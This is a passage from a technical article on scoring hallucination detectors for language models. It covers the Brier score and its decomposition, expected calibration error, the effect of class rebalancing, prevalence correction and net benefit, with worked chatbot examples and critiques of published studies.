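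Yeats and colleagues divide the AUPRC by the prevalence to compare detectors across models with different error rates. The last two columns apply this to the endoscopy results. The baseline becomes 1 for every model, which makes RadFlag's weak performance obvious, but the maximum becomes 1/π, which differs between models. ReXTrust's ratio is therefore 1.27 on MedGemma-4B and 2.02 on Lingshu-32B, although its AUC is slightly higher on MedGemma-4B. The maximum also matters for the onset tokens, where Gupta and Buscaldi describe BERT-CRF's AUPRC as a 15-fold improvement over chance. At 2.4% prevalence, the highest possible improvement is about 41-fold, while on MedGemma-4B even a perfect detector would be less than a third better than chance.

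## The Brier score: how good the probabilities are

A classifier's AUC stays the same whether it gives a suspicious response a 30% risk of being hallucinated or a 90% risk, as long as the ranking does not change. The difference matters to anyone who uses the number itself, for instance to show users a percentage or to decide whether a response is worth checking. The Brier score evaluates these numbers. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a hallucinated item and 0 for any other:

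Brier score = average of (p − y)².

A perfect classifier scores 0, and one that is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose two classifiers flag the same 135 chatbot responses. The first gives every flagged response a probability of 0.296 and every other response 0.0116, which are the true shares of hallucinations in the two groups (40 / 135 and 10 / 865). The second gives 0.9 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, both have the same confusion matrix and therefore the same G-mean (84.9%). Both also have an AUC of 0.85, but their squared errors are very different.

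| Responses | Number | Summed error with 0.296 and 0.0116 | Summed error with 0.9 and 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, hallucinated | 40 | 19.81 | 0.40 |
| Flagged, sound | 95 | 8.34 | 76.95 |
| Not flagged, hallucinated | 10 | 9.77 | 8.10 |
| Not flagged, sound | 855 | 0.11 | 8.55 |
| Total | 1,000 | 38.03 | 94.00 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives Brier scores of 0.038 and 0.094. Most of the second classifier's error comes from 95 sound responses to which it assigned a 90% probability of being hallucinated. But both scores look small on a scale from 0 to 1, and a reader who saw only the 0.094 might think it was a good result.

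### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Under many grading systems, forecasters could get a better grade by "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to hedge.

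A short calculation shows why squared error works. If a response has a true probability q of being hallucinated and the classifier reports p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when p = q. Reporting the true probability therefore gives a lower expected score than any other report. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

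The absolute difference between p and y, which may seem simpler, lacks this property. Its expected value is q + (1 − 2q)p, which rises with p whenever q is below one half. For a response with a 30% risk, reporting zero would therefore give the lowest expected error. In the chatbot case, reporting zero for every response gives a mean absolute error of 0.050, while the accurate probabilities of 0.296 and 0.0116 give 0.076. When hallucinations are rare, a team that selects classifiers by absolute error could easily choose one that never reports any risk.

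Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every class. With two classes, it counts each error twice, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern value. His example of ten rain forecasts scores 0.19, which would now be 0.095. The first chatbot classifier would score 0.076 under the original formula.

### The score of a constant forecast

By the same identity, a classifier that reports the same probability c for every item has a Brier score of (c − π)² + π(1 − π). This score is lowest when c equals the prevalence π, which gives a baseline of π(1 − π). At 5% prevalence, the baseline is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The first chatbot classifier (0.038) does better than the baseline. The second (0.094) does worse, with about twice the baseline score, even though it catches 80% of the hallucinations.

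The Brier skill score expresses the comparison as one number:

skill score = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π)).

The skill score is 1 for perfect probabilities, 0 for always forecasting the prevalence, and negative for anything worse than that. The two chatbot classifiers have skill scores of +0.20 and −0.98. Higher is better for the skill score but lower is better for the Brier score, so readers need to know which one a table contains, and the HaDes benchmark's results table confuses the two.

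Brier made the same comparison. It rained on three of the ten occasions in his example, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 30% every time. In modern terms, that constant forecast would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, which gives a skill score of 0.55.

The next table shows why a Brier score means little without its baseline. The chatbot classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% throughout, and its two probabilities are assumed to be accurate at each prevalence.

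| Prevalence | Always forecasting the prevalence | Chatbot classifier | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.1263 | +0.49 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0380 | +0.20 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0094 | +0.05 |

As hallucinations become rarer, the Brier score falls from 0.126 to 0.009. This apparent improvement is misleading because the baseline score, which comes from predicting a constant probability, falls even faster. At 1% prevalence, the classifier is barely better than that constant. The skill score shows whether the classifier's probabilities improve on the baseline, but it also changes with prevalence, so skill scores from different test sets are not fully comparable.

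### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A poor Brier score can mean that the probabilities are wrong or that the classifier cannot separate the classes. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) splits the score into three terms that distinguish these causes.

Group the items by the probability they received. Let P be the probability given to a group, f the share of the group that is hallucinated, and w the group's share of all items. By the identity above, the mean squared error within a group is (P − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaged over the groups, f(1 − f) equals π(1 − π) minus the average of (f − π)². The Brier score is therefore

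sum of w(P − f)² − sum of w(f − π)² + π(1 − π),

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies differ from the overall prevalence, so a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the test set and equals the score of the constant forecast. In the chatbot case it is 0.0475 for every classifier.

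| Probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.296 and 0.0116 | 0 | 0.0095 | 0.0380 | +0.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.0560 | 0.0095 | 0.0940 | −0.98 | 0.85 |
| Five values from 0.80 to 0.008 | 0 | 0.0193 | 0.0282 | +0.41 | 0.90 |
| The same five values, halved | 0.0055 | 0.0193 | 0.0336 | +0.29 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 for every response | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.50 |
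| 0 for every response | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0500 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

The first two classifiers have the same resolution because they divide the responses into the same groups. The third row uses the five calibrated scores from the section on the G-mean. Its resolution is twice as high, because merging the five groups into "flagged" and "not flagged" discards the difference between a response with an 80% risk and one with a 10% risk. Halving the five scores doesn't change the AUC or the resolution, but it worsens the reliability term.

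Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to read the terms. The reliability term is how much the Brier score improves when each forecast is replaced with the observed frequency in its group. For the second chatbot classifier, it is 0.094 − 0.038 = 0.056. The resolution term is how much these corrected forecasts improve on the constant forecast, which is 0.0475 − 0.038 = 0.0095.

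This reading also suggests that reliability is easier to fix than resolution. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert note that one can always correct reliability statistically, at least in principle, but that such a correction cannot improve resolution. A developer with labelled data could use a lookup table to turn 0.9 into 0.296 and 0.1 into 0.0116, but would need a better classifier to better distinguish hallucinated responses from sound ones.

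Brier had already warned that it is not enough for forecast probabilities to match observed frequencies, because the most useful forecasts are those near 0 or 1. His own forecasters had trouble both matching the frequencies and making forecasts near 0 or 1. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only about half the times they gave a probability of 80% or more. He attributed some of the early criticism of his score to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with confidence.

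Murphy's groups cause a problem when a classifier gives almost every response a different score. Each group then contains one response, its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the "corrected" forecasts are perfect. Evaluators usually avoid this by sorting scores into bins. But if they use each bin's average score as its forecast, the three terms add up to the Brier score of those averages, which generally differs from the Brier score of the original scores. Siegert instead calculates the terms as differences between Brier scores, so the corrected forecasts can come from any reasonable method, including a smooth curve that needs no bins.

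### A harder baseline for four medical models

Always forecasting the overall prevalence is a weak baseline if the user knows more than that. Siegert recommends comparing a forecast with whatever one would use without it, which may itself have some skill. For example, forecasters without a weather model would still know that July is warmer than January. Similarly, someone without a hallucination detector may know which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong.

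The choice of baseline changes how we interpret the Brier scores in a study of medical question answering. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, put about 21,000 questions to each of four open models. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether an answer would be hallucinated, using the activations of one layer recorded before the model wrote the answer. The Brier scores range from 0.119 to 0.174.

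The questions come from four datasets with very different hallucination rates. Meditron-7B, for example, hallucinated on 74% of questions from US medical licensing exams and on 5% of a large set of automatically generated questions about research articles. The next table therefore adds a second baseline, which uses the hallucination rate of a question's dataset as its forecast and no other information about the question. Both baselines can be calculated from the published counts.

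| Model | Prevalence | Detector's Brier score | Overall rate | Skill over it | Dataset rates | Skill over them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioMistral-7B | 44.6% | 0.174 | 0.247 | +0.30 | 0.194 | +0.10 |
| Meditron-7B | 55.7% | 0.161 | 0.247 | +0.35 | 0.163 | +0.01 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 57.3% | 0.171 | 0.245 | +0.30 | 0.168 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.8% | 0.119 | 0.165 | +0.28 | 0.153 | +0.22 |

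The detector for Llama-3.1 has the lowest Brier score and also the lowest skill against the overall rate, because Llama-3.1 hallucinates less often, which lowers the baseline score. Against the dataset rates, it has the highest skill by far. The detectors for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA do no better than a forecast based only on the hallucination rate of each question's dataset. These comparisons assume that the Brier scores cover the pooled questions, as the published hallucination rates do.

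The AUC supports this interpretation. Scoring each PMC-LLaMA answer by its dataset's hallucination rate would give an AUC of 0.758, close to the detector's 0.767. For Llama-3.1, the same method would give 0.667, compared with the detector's 0.863. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested detectors on only the licensing-exam questions, the AUC was 0.586 for PMC-LLaMA and 0.785 for Llama-3.1.

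The four detectors also have a reported calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04, which suggests that their probabilities are close to the observed frequencies. They could still have learned little beyond the type of question, since using each dataset's rate as the prediction for all its questions would also be perfectly calibrated.

### Expected calibration error

The figures of 0.02 to 0.04 are expected calibration errors (ECE). To calculate an ECE, evaluators sort the items into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the share of items that are hallucinated, then average these differences with each bin weighted by its size. The ECE is zero for the first chatbot classifier. For the second it is

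0.135 × |0.9 − 0.296| + 0.865 × |0.1 − 0.0116| ≈ 0.158.

Unlike the Brier score, the ECE has no term for resolution. Forecasting 5% for every chatbot response also gives an ECE of zero, although it doesn't help find the hallucinations. Forecasting zero for every response gives an ECE equal to the prevalence. Onset tokens make up 0.48% of the tokens in Mistral's output, so a program that reported no risk for any token would have an ECE of 0.005.

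The ECE can also miss severe errors, because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. Many papers write the formula with "accuracy" and "confidence". In one version, confidence is the probability of the label the classifier chose, and accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct. This version gives the second chatbot classifier an ECE of only 0.005. The classifier is 90% confident in every label, so all responses fall in the same bin, where 89.5% of the labels are correct. But only 30% of the "hallucinated" labels are correct, compared with 99% of the others. A paper that reports an ECE for a rare class should therefore state that it compares the predicted probability of hallucination with the observed frequency.

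Cherif's benchmark shows that the ECE can have little to do with how well a classifier finds hallucinations. About 56.5% of the benchmark's 600 responses are hallucinated. The last row of the table adds a constant forecast, which gives every response that same probability of being hallucinated.

| Method | AUC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-evaluation (the model rates its own claims) | 0.688 | 0.390 |
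| Self-consistency (agreement among five answers) | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment model (does the evidence support the claim?) | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy, reversed | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Language model as judge, reversed | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval and verification, reversed | 0.454 | 0.510 |
| Always forecasting 56.5% | 0.500 | 0 |

Semantic entropy has by far the best calibration of the six methods but almost no ability to rank responses. Cherif concludes that calibration and discrimination are separate properties. The constant forecast is stronger evidence for this, because it has a better ECE than all six methods but cannot rank responses at all. For a developer with labelled data, self-evaluation would be a better starting point than semantic entropy, because it ranks responses best and recalibration could reduce its large calibration error.

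Reversing a score from s to 1 − s changes its distance from the observed frequency, although the benchmark paper describes the reversal of three methods' scores as having no effect on calibration. Reversal made the retrieval method's calibration worse. The method gave nearly every response a score of about 0.94, an error of about 0.38 compared with the hallucination rate of 56.5%. After reversal, the scores are about 0.06 and the error is about 0.51, which matches the published 0.510.

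### A detector with a Brier score of 0.022

A very low Brier score can reflect real skill and still be a poor guide to how well a detector will work in practice. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, study code that tries to import packages that do not exist. Attackers can register these package names and publish malicious code under them. The detector looks up each name in PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and gives a missing name a probability of about 0.98 of being hallucinated. The developers chose this value because a failed lookup is nearly conclusive. The detector can adjust it as people confirm or reject its flags.

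They tested it on 1,734 pieces of code from six models and reported a Brier score of 0.022. Of those pieces, 244 (14.1%) contain a hallucinated import, so forecasting a probability of 14.1% for every piece would score 0.141 × 0.859 ≈ 0.121. The detector's skill score is therefore about 0.82, much higher than any in the medical study.

However, all 244 hallucinations occurred in the 600 pieces of code from a stress test that asked for obscure or invented libraries. The other 1,134 pieces came from realistic programming tasks and contained none. A forecast of 40.7% for the stress test and zero for the realistic tasks would score about 0.083, and measured against that forecast, the detector's skill falls to about 0.74. On the realistic tasks alone, the uncertainty term is zero, so the skill score is undefined. The test therefore provides no evidence of how well the detector would find the rare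 hallucinations that ordinary programming might produce.

A more serious problem is that the labels came from the same kind of registry lookup as the detector's main rule. A program that only looked up each name would agree with the labels every time and have a Brier score of zero. Hillah and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the simple lookup as an upper bound, not a competitor. Still, the detector's score of 0.022 mostly measures how far it departs from the lookup that produced the labels.

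A second version of the detector also flags packages that exist but look suspicious, such as recently registered ones with no named author. It raised ten extra flags, each with a probability of 0.30, for two packages. The labels count both packages as real, so each flag adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the summed error, and the Brier score rises only to 0.023. We can't tell from these labels whether the extra warnings were useful.

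Hillah and colleagues report the ECE for the full test set and for the flagged items alone. On the flagged items, it is 0.016 for the first version and 0.029 for the second. They consider the ECE on the full test set uninformative because it would be very small even for a program that always reported zero. That would be true on the realistic tasks, but on the full test set such a program would have an ECE of 0.141, equal to the prevalence. They also point out that the ECE for flagged items ignores every hallucination the detector missed, which is why they added the Brier score.

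The published precision and recall imply that the first version missed 29 hallucinations and raised 10 false alarms. The evaluators gave all unflagged code a hallucination probability of zero, so each miss adds 1 to the summed error, and the misses account for about three quarters of the Brier score. Of the 1,509 unflagged pieces, 29 (1.9%) were hallucinated. Giving each unflagged piece a probability of 1.9% instead of zero would have improved the Brier score by only about 0.0003.

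Squared error is limited for rare events because the difference between "impossible" and "one in fifty" hardly affects the score, though it can matter a great deal to someone guarding against a rare attack. The log loss, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is much more sensitive to this difference, and it becomes infinite if something given a probability of zero happens. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) interpret the Brier score as an average cost over all thresholds and note that the log loss gives more weight to extreme cost ratios. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that the Brier score and log loss each appeared in fewer than 15% of them.

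### Separate Brier scores for each class

Since sound responses dominate the average, it seems natural to calculate the Brier score separately for each class. The overall score is the average of the two, weighted by prevalence:

Brier score = π × (score on hallucinated items) + (1 − π) × (score on the rest).

| Probabilities | Hallucinated responses | Sound responses | All responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
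| 0.296 and 0.0116 | 0.592 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| 0.05 for every response | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| 1 for every response | 0 | 1 | 0.950 |

The Brier score on one class is not a proper score, because moving every probability towards that class improves it. The first classifier scores very poorly on hallucinated responses, although its probabilities are exactly right. It gives most of them a probability of 0.296 because it cannot distinguish them from the 95 sound responses in the same group. The overconfident classifier scores much better, and one that gives every response a hallucination probability of 1 gets a perfect score.

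*Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* (Wallace and Dahabreh, 2012) argues that classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probability that rare-class items belong to that class, even when overall calibration seems good. The paper proposes drawing many balanced samples from the training data, calibrating a classifier on each, and averaging the results. It reports large improvements on the rare class with little effect on overall calibration.

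van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, dispute evidence of this kind. They criticise a 2014 paper by Wallace and Dahabreh for using class-specific Brier scores to claim that discarding common items improves the probabilities for the rare class. A lower score on that class, they object, shows only that its probabilities have moved closer to 1.

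The table supports their objection. Low average probabilities for hallucinated items are expected when many of those items resemble sound ones. A classifier trained on very few positives may underestimate risk, but to show this, an evaluator would have to select responses by their predicted probability and find that more of them were hallucinated than predicted. A class-specific Brier score cannot show it, because the score for the hallucinated class uses only hallucinated responses, and finding that their probabilities were below 1 does not show poor calibration.

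Averaging the two class scores equally amounts to calculating the Brier score for a population in which half the items are hallucinated. The best probabilities for that population would be far too high where hallucinations are rare, so equal averaging does not solve the problem either.

### How rebalanced training inflates probabilities

Many developers rebalance their training data when one class is rare. Undersampling discards items from the common class until the classes are equal, while oversampling copies items from the rare class. SMOTE, a variant of oversampling, creates artificial items between existing rare ones. Class weights multiply the training error on rare items, which has much the same effect as copying them.

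All of these methods train a classifier as if hallucinations were more common than they are. Suppose the chatbot classifier were trained on equal numbers of hallucinated and sound responses and kept the same sensitivity and false positive rate. In that data, 88.9% of flagged responses and 18.2% of unflagged responses would be hallucinated, so a classifier that fit the data accurately would assign them probabilities of 0.889 and 0.182. On the real responses, these probabilities have a Brier score of 0.111 and a skill score of −1.33. The ranking is the same as before, so the AUC is still 0.85.

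van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied this effect with logistic regression. In a case study, they predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using data on 3,369 patients, of whom 20% had a malignant tumour. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without rebalancing. Without it, the predicted risks were about right on average. After rebalancing, the predicted odds of malignancy were roughly four times too high.

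They then simulated 24 situations with different prevalences, sample sizes and numbers of predictors, running each 2,000 times. They measured the error by the calibration intercept, the constant one must add to the predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high. If rebalancing changes only the prevalence the classifier learns, the intercept should equal the logarithm of the original odds, π / (1 − π). The intercepts in the simulations were close to this value.

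| Positives before rebalancing | Intercept expected from the odds | Median intercepts in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

An intercept of −4.5 means the predicted odds are about 90 times too high. Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. Rebalancing did not consistently improve the AUC. Undersampling often lowered it, particularly when positives were very rare, because it left so little data to learn from.

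Rebalancing does raise sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5, which helps explain its popularity. In the tumour data, the original model found about 30% of malignant tumours at that threshold, with a specificity of 96%. Rebalanced models found about 70% to 75%, with a specificity between 70% and 80%. But lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave similar results without distorting the probabilities.

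These results come from logistic regression with modest numbers of predictors, not from neural networks that read text. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to other machine learning methods. In all the simulations, models trained without a correction for imbalance were calibrated at least as well as corrected models, which overestimated risk.

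### Correcting the prevalence

A developer who knows the prevalence in the training data can correct the inflated probabilities with a formula. Convert each probability to odds, p / (1 − p), then multiply by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones:

corrected odds = predicted odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

Moving from 50% to 5% prevalence means dividing the odds by 19. The chatbot classifier's probability of 0.889 corresponds to odds of 8, and dividing by 19 gives odds of 8/19, or a probability of 0.296. Likewise, 0.182 becomes 0.0116. These are the original accurate probabilities, so the Brier score falls back from 0.111 to 0.038.

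The formula also applies when nobody deliberately rebalanced the training data. If half the items in a benchmark are hallucinated, a classifier trained on it needs the same correction before its probabilities are meaningful for a chatbot that hallucinates in 5% of its responses.

The correction requires an estimate of the new prevalence, and an error in that estimate makes the corrected probabilities wrong. If hallucinations made up 2% of responses and the developer assumed 5%, the classifier would assign flagged responses a 0.296 probability of being hallucinations when the true share was 0.14. A developer who knows the classifier's error rates can estimate the prevalence by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of responses flagged and dividing the result by Youden's J. For the chatbot this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.05.

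The formula assumes that hallucinated and sound responses in use each resemble their counterparts in training. It also assumes that the classifier's probabilities were accurate for the rebalanced data. If the classifier was overconfident for a reason other than the rebalancing, dividing the odds by 19 won't correct that.

Recalibration on labelled data with the natural prevalence depends less on these assumptions. van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the simplest version, which adds one constant to all the log-odds and estimates that constant from the original, imbalanced data. This brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except when undersampling left about 25 positives and 25 negatives to fit 24 predictors and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge.

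Platt scaling is a more flexible method that fits a logistic regression with the classifier's output as its only input. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines the method's limitations for classifiers trained on undersampled data, whose predictions it describes as severely biased. One difficulty follows from the prevalence correction above, which shifts the log-odds by a constant. A logistic regression can reproduce that shift only if its input is the log-odds. If the input is the probability itself, the fitted curve has the wrong shape, and some probabilities will remain too high or too low.

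Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration did not always remove the overestimation caused by rebalancing. A developer who needs probabilities therefore has good reason to train on the original data first, and to rebalance only if doing so improves the ranking enough to justify the extra recalibration.

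## Choosing the threshold from costs and workload

A developer who knows how bad each kind of error is can calculate the threshold directly, without maximising F1 or the G-mean. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. For a response with probability p of being hallucinated, flagging and not flagging are equally costly when C_FN / C_FP = (1 − p) / p, as explained with the G-mean. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

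p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a reviewer's check costs $2 and always catches a hallucination that would otherwise do $40 of harm. A false alarm wastes $2, while a miss costs $38 because the developer suffers the $40 of harm but saves the $2 cost of the check. The threshold is therefore 2 / (2 + 38), or 5%.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. At a 5% threshold, the overconfident chatbot classifier, which gives every response either 0.9 or 0.1, would flag all 1,000 responses. The classifier that gives the same two groups 0.296 and 0.0116 would flag only the 135 responses in the first group. Flores and colleagues note that finding the best threshold for a poorly calibrated classifier amounts to recalibrating it.

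Few people can quantify the harm of a hallucination, but they can set the threshold by deciding how many flagged responses they would read to find one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, someone willing to read up to 20 flagged responses to find one hallucination has a threshold of 5%.

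### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how useful a classifier's flags are to someone with threshold t. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives at an exchange rate set by t:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where N is the number of items. At t = 5%, 19 false alarms cancel out one hallucination found. The chatbot classifier's net benefit is then 0.040 − 0.095/19 = 0.035, the same as finding 35 hallucinations per 1,000 responses with no false alarms.

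Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero. The next table gives the net benefit per 1,000 responses for three other policies. The first flags everything, the second keeps the classifier's 135 flags at every threshold, and the third uses the five calibrated scores to flag every response that scores above t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Flag everything | Same 135 flags | Flag scores above t |
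| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 40.4 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| 5% | 19 | 0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 4 | −187.5 | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| 50% | 1 | −900.0 | −55.0 | 15.0 |

The 135 flags beat both flagging nothing and flagging everything only when t is between about 1.2% and 29.6%. The classifier differs from flagging nothing only on the 135 flagged responses, 29.6% of which are hallucinated, so flagging them is worthwhile only if t is below 29.6%. It differs from flagging everything only on the 865 unflagged responses, 1.2% of which are hallucinated, so skipping them is worthwhile only if t is above 1.2%. The upper limit is the precision for the "hallucinated" label, and the lower limit is one minus the precision for the "not hallucinated" label.

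The classifier is worth running if a miss is between 2.4 and 85.5 times as bad as a false alarm. This range depends on prevalence. If 1% of responses were hallucinated and the error rates stayed the same, t would have to be between 0.2% and 7.5%. A developer with a t of 10% should use these flags at 5% prevalence but ignore them at 1%.

If the current policy is to check everything, it may be more natural to count the checks saved, as Vickers and colleagues recommend. The chatbot classifier saves 855 unnecessary checks but misses 10 hallucinations, which at t = 5% are as bad as 190 unnecessary checks. The net gain is equivalent to saving 665 unnecessary checks without missing any hallucinations.

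Maximising F1 can give a different threshold. F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the number of flags and the number of hallucinated items. Flagging one more response that has probability t of being hallucinated adds 2t on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if t is more than half the current F1. With the five chatbot scores, F1 peaks at 61.0% with 55 flags, which corresponds to a threshold of 30.5% and implies that a miss is only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For a developer whose real threshold is 5%, those 55 flags have a net benefit of 30.8 per 1,000, compared with 35.0 for the 135 flags.

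Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, find the same conflict in a cancer example. They prefer a highly sensitive test because a missed cancer can be fatal. Net benefit ranks that test first, but a more specific test has the highest F1.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

Unlike net benefit, which requires a threshold, the Brier score averages over all thresholds. This can be shown by scaling the costs as Hand does, so that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t.

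Consider a sound response with a predicted probability of p. The classifier wrongly flags it at every threshold below p, so its total cost over all thresholds is

∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2.

If the response is hallucinated, the classifier misses it at every threshold above p, and the total cost is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2.

Doubling these costs gives p² and (1 − p)², the squared errors in the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost per item when every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally. Flores and colleagues, who credit this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues, omit the factor of two from their theorem but include it in their proof. The omission doesn't affect how the score ranks classifiers.

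Accuracy uses only one of these thresholds, t = 0.5. Both kinds of error then have a cost of one half, so the average cost is half the share of wrong labels.

When hallucinations are rare, much of the Brier score can come from thresholds that few developers would choose. The chatbot classifier with probabilities of 0.296 and 0.0116 has a Brier score of 0.038. About 65% of that score comes from thresholds above 29.6%, where the classifier flags nothing. About a third of the score comes from thresholds above 50%, which make sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss.

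### Restricting the score to plausible thresholds

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) shows how the Brier score can favour the wrong test. In its example, 20% of cancer patients have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, while missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so a reasonable threshold is to remove them at a predicted risk of about 5% or more.

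| Test or policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 95% | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 50% | 0.410 | 0.169 |
| Treat nobody | 0.200 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 0.800 | 0.158 |

The specific test has the better Brier score, even though treating everybody would be better than relying on it. Treating nobody also scores far better than treating everybody. These scores treat each test result as a probability of 0 or 1. If the probability is instead the true share of affected patients among those with that result, the specific test still scores better, but the gap narrows, with 0.117 for the specific test and 0.139 for the other.

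Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide whether a test or model should be used in practice. They say they are not arguing against the score in general, and they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

Flores and colleagues interpret the problem as one of averaging over thresholds that no clinician would consider, and propose a Brier score restricted to a plausible range from a to b. To calculate it, raise every probability below a to a, lower every probability above b to b, and do the same to the true labels. Then

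restricted score = (Brier score of the adjusted probabilities − Brier score of the adjusted labels) / (b − a).

Like the ordinary Brier score, this is twice the average cost, but only over thresholds between a and b. The next table applies it to the chatbot classifier and a more cautious one that flags only 20 responses, all of them hallucinated. Each classifier gives accurate probabilities for its two groups.

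| Classifier | Brier score | Restricted score, 5% to 20% | Net benefit per 1,000 at 5% | Net benefit per 1,000 at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot (40 found, 95 false alarms) | 0.038 | 0.041 | 35.0 | 16.3 |
| Cautious (20 found, no false alarms) | 0.029 | 0.053 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The cautious classifier has the better Brier score, but the chatbot classifier has the better restricted score. The restricted score is an average over a range of thresholds, so the classifier with the better score can still be worse in part of that range. The chatbot classifier finds 20 more hallucinations but raises 95 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio corresponds to a threshold of about 17%, above which the cautious classifier is better. Vickers and colleagues would recommend a classifier outright only if it has the highest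 net benefit across the whole plausible range of thresholds.

Restricting the range of thresholds also means that the score no longer rewards accurate probabilities outside it. With an upper limit of 20%, a response with a true risk of 30% contributes the same score whether the classifier reports 25% or 90%. This does no harm if every user's threshold is in the range, but it matters if users see the percentages.

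Flores and colleagues repeated Assel and colleagues' comparison with a million simulated patients. Their restricted score for 5% to 20% gave nearly the same order as net benefit at 5%. However, the model they label well calibrated has a worse ordinary Brier score (0.17) than the one that underestimates risk (0.15). Both models should rank patients identically, so in a sample this large the well-calibrated one should score better if the models are labelled correctly, as it does in the original table.

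Their second example uses real breast cancer data. Guidelines recommend preventive treatment at different risk thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. A model they modified to focus on a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of four models (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others). But it had the best restricted score over the guidelines' range, at 0.000545 compared with 0.000662.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) recommends reporting the Brier score alongside measures of calibration and practical usefulness. This seems sensible for hallucination classifiers, because a developer choosing a threshold needs different information from a user reading a displayed percentage.

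### Which metrics researchers report

When the user can flag any number of items, Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit if the threshold is known and the Brier score or log loss if it is uncertain. When the number of flags is fixed, they recommend precision or recall among the flagged items, or the AUC if that number is not yet known.

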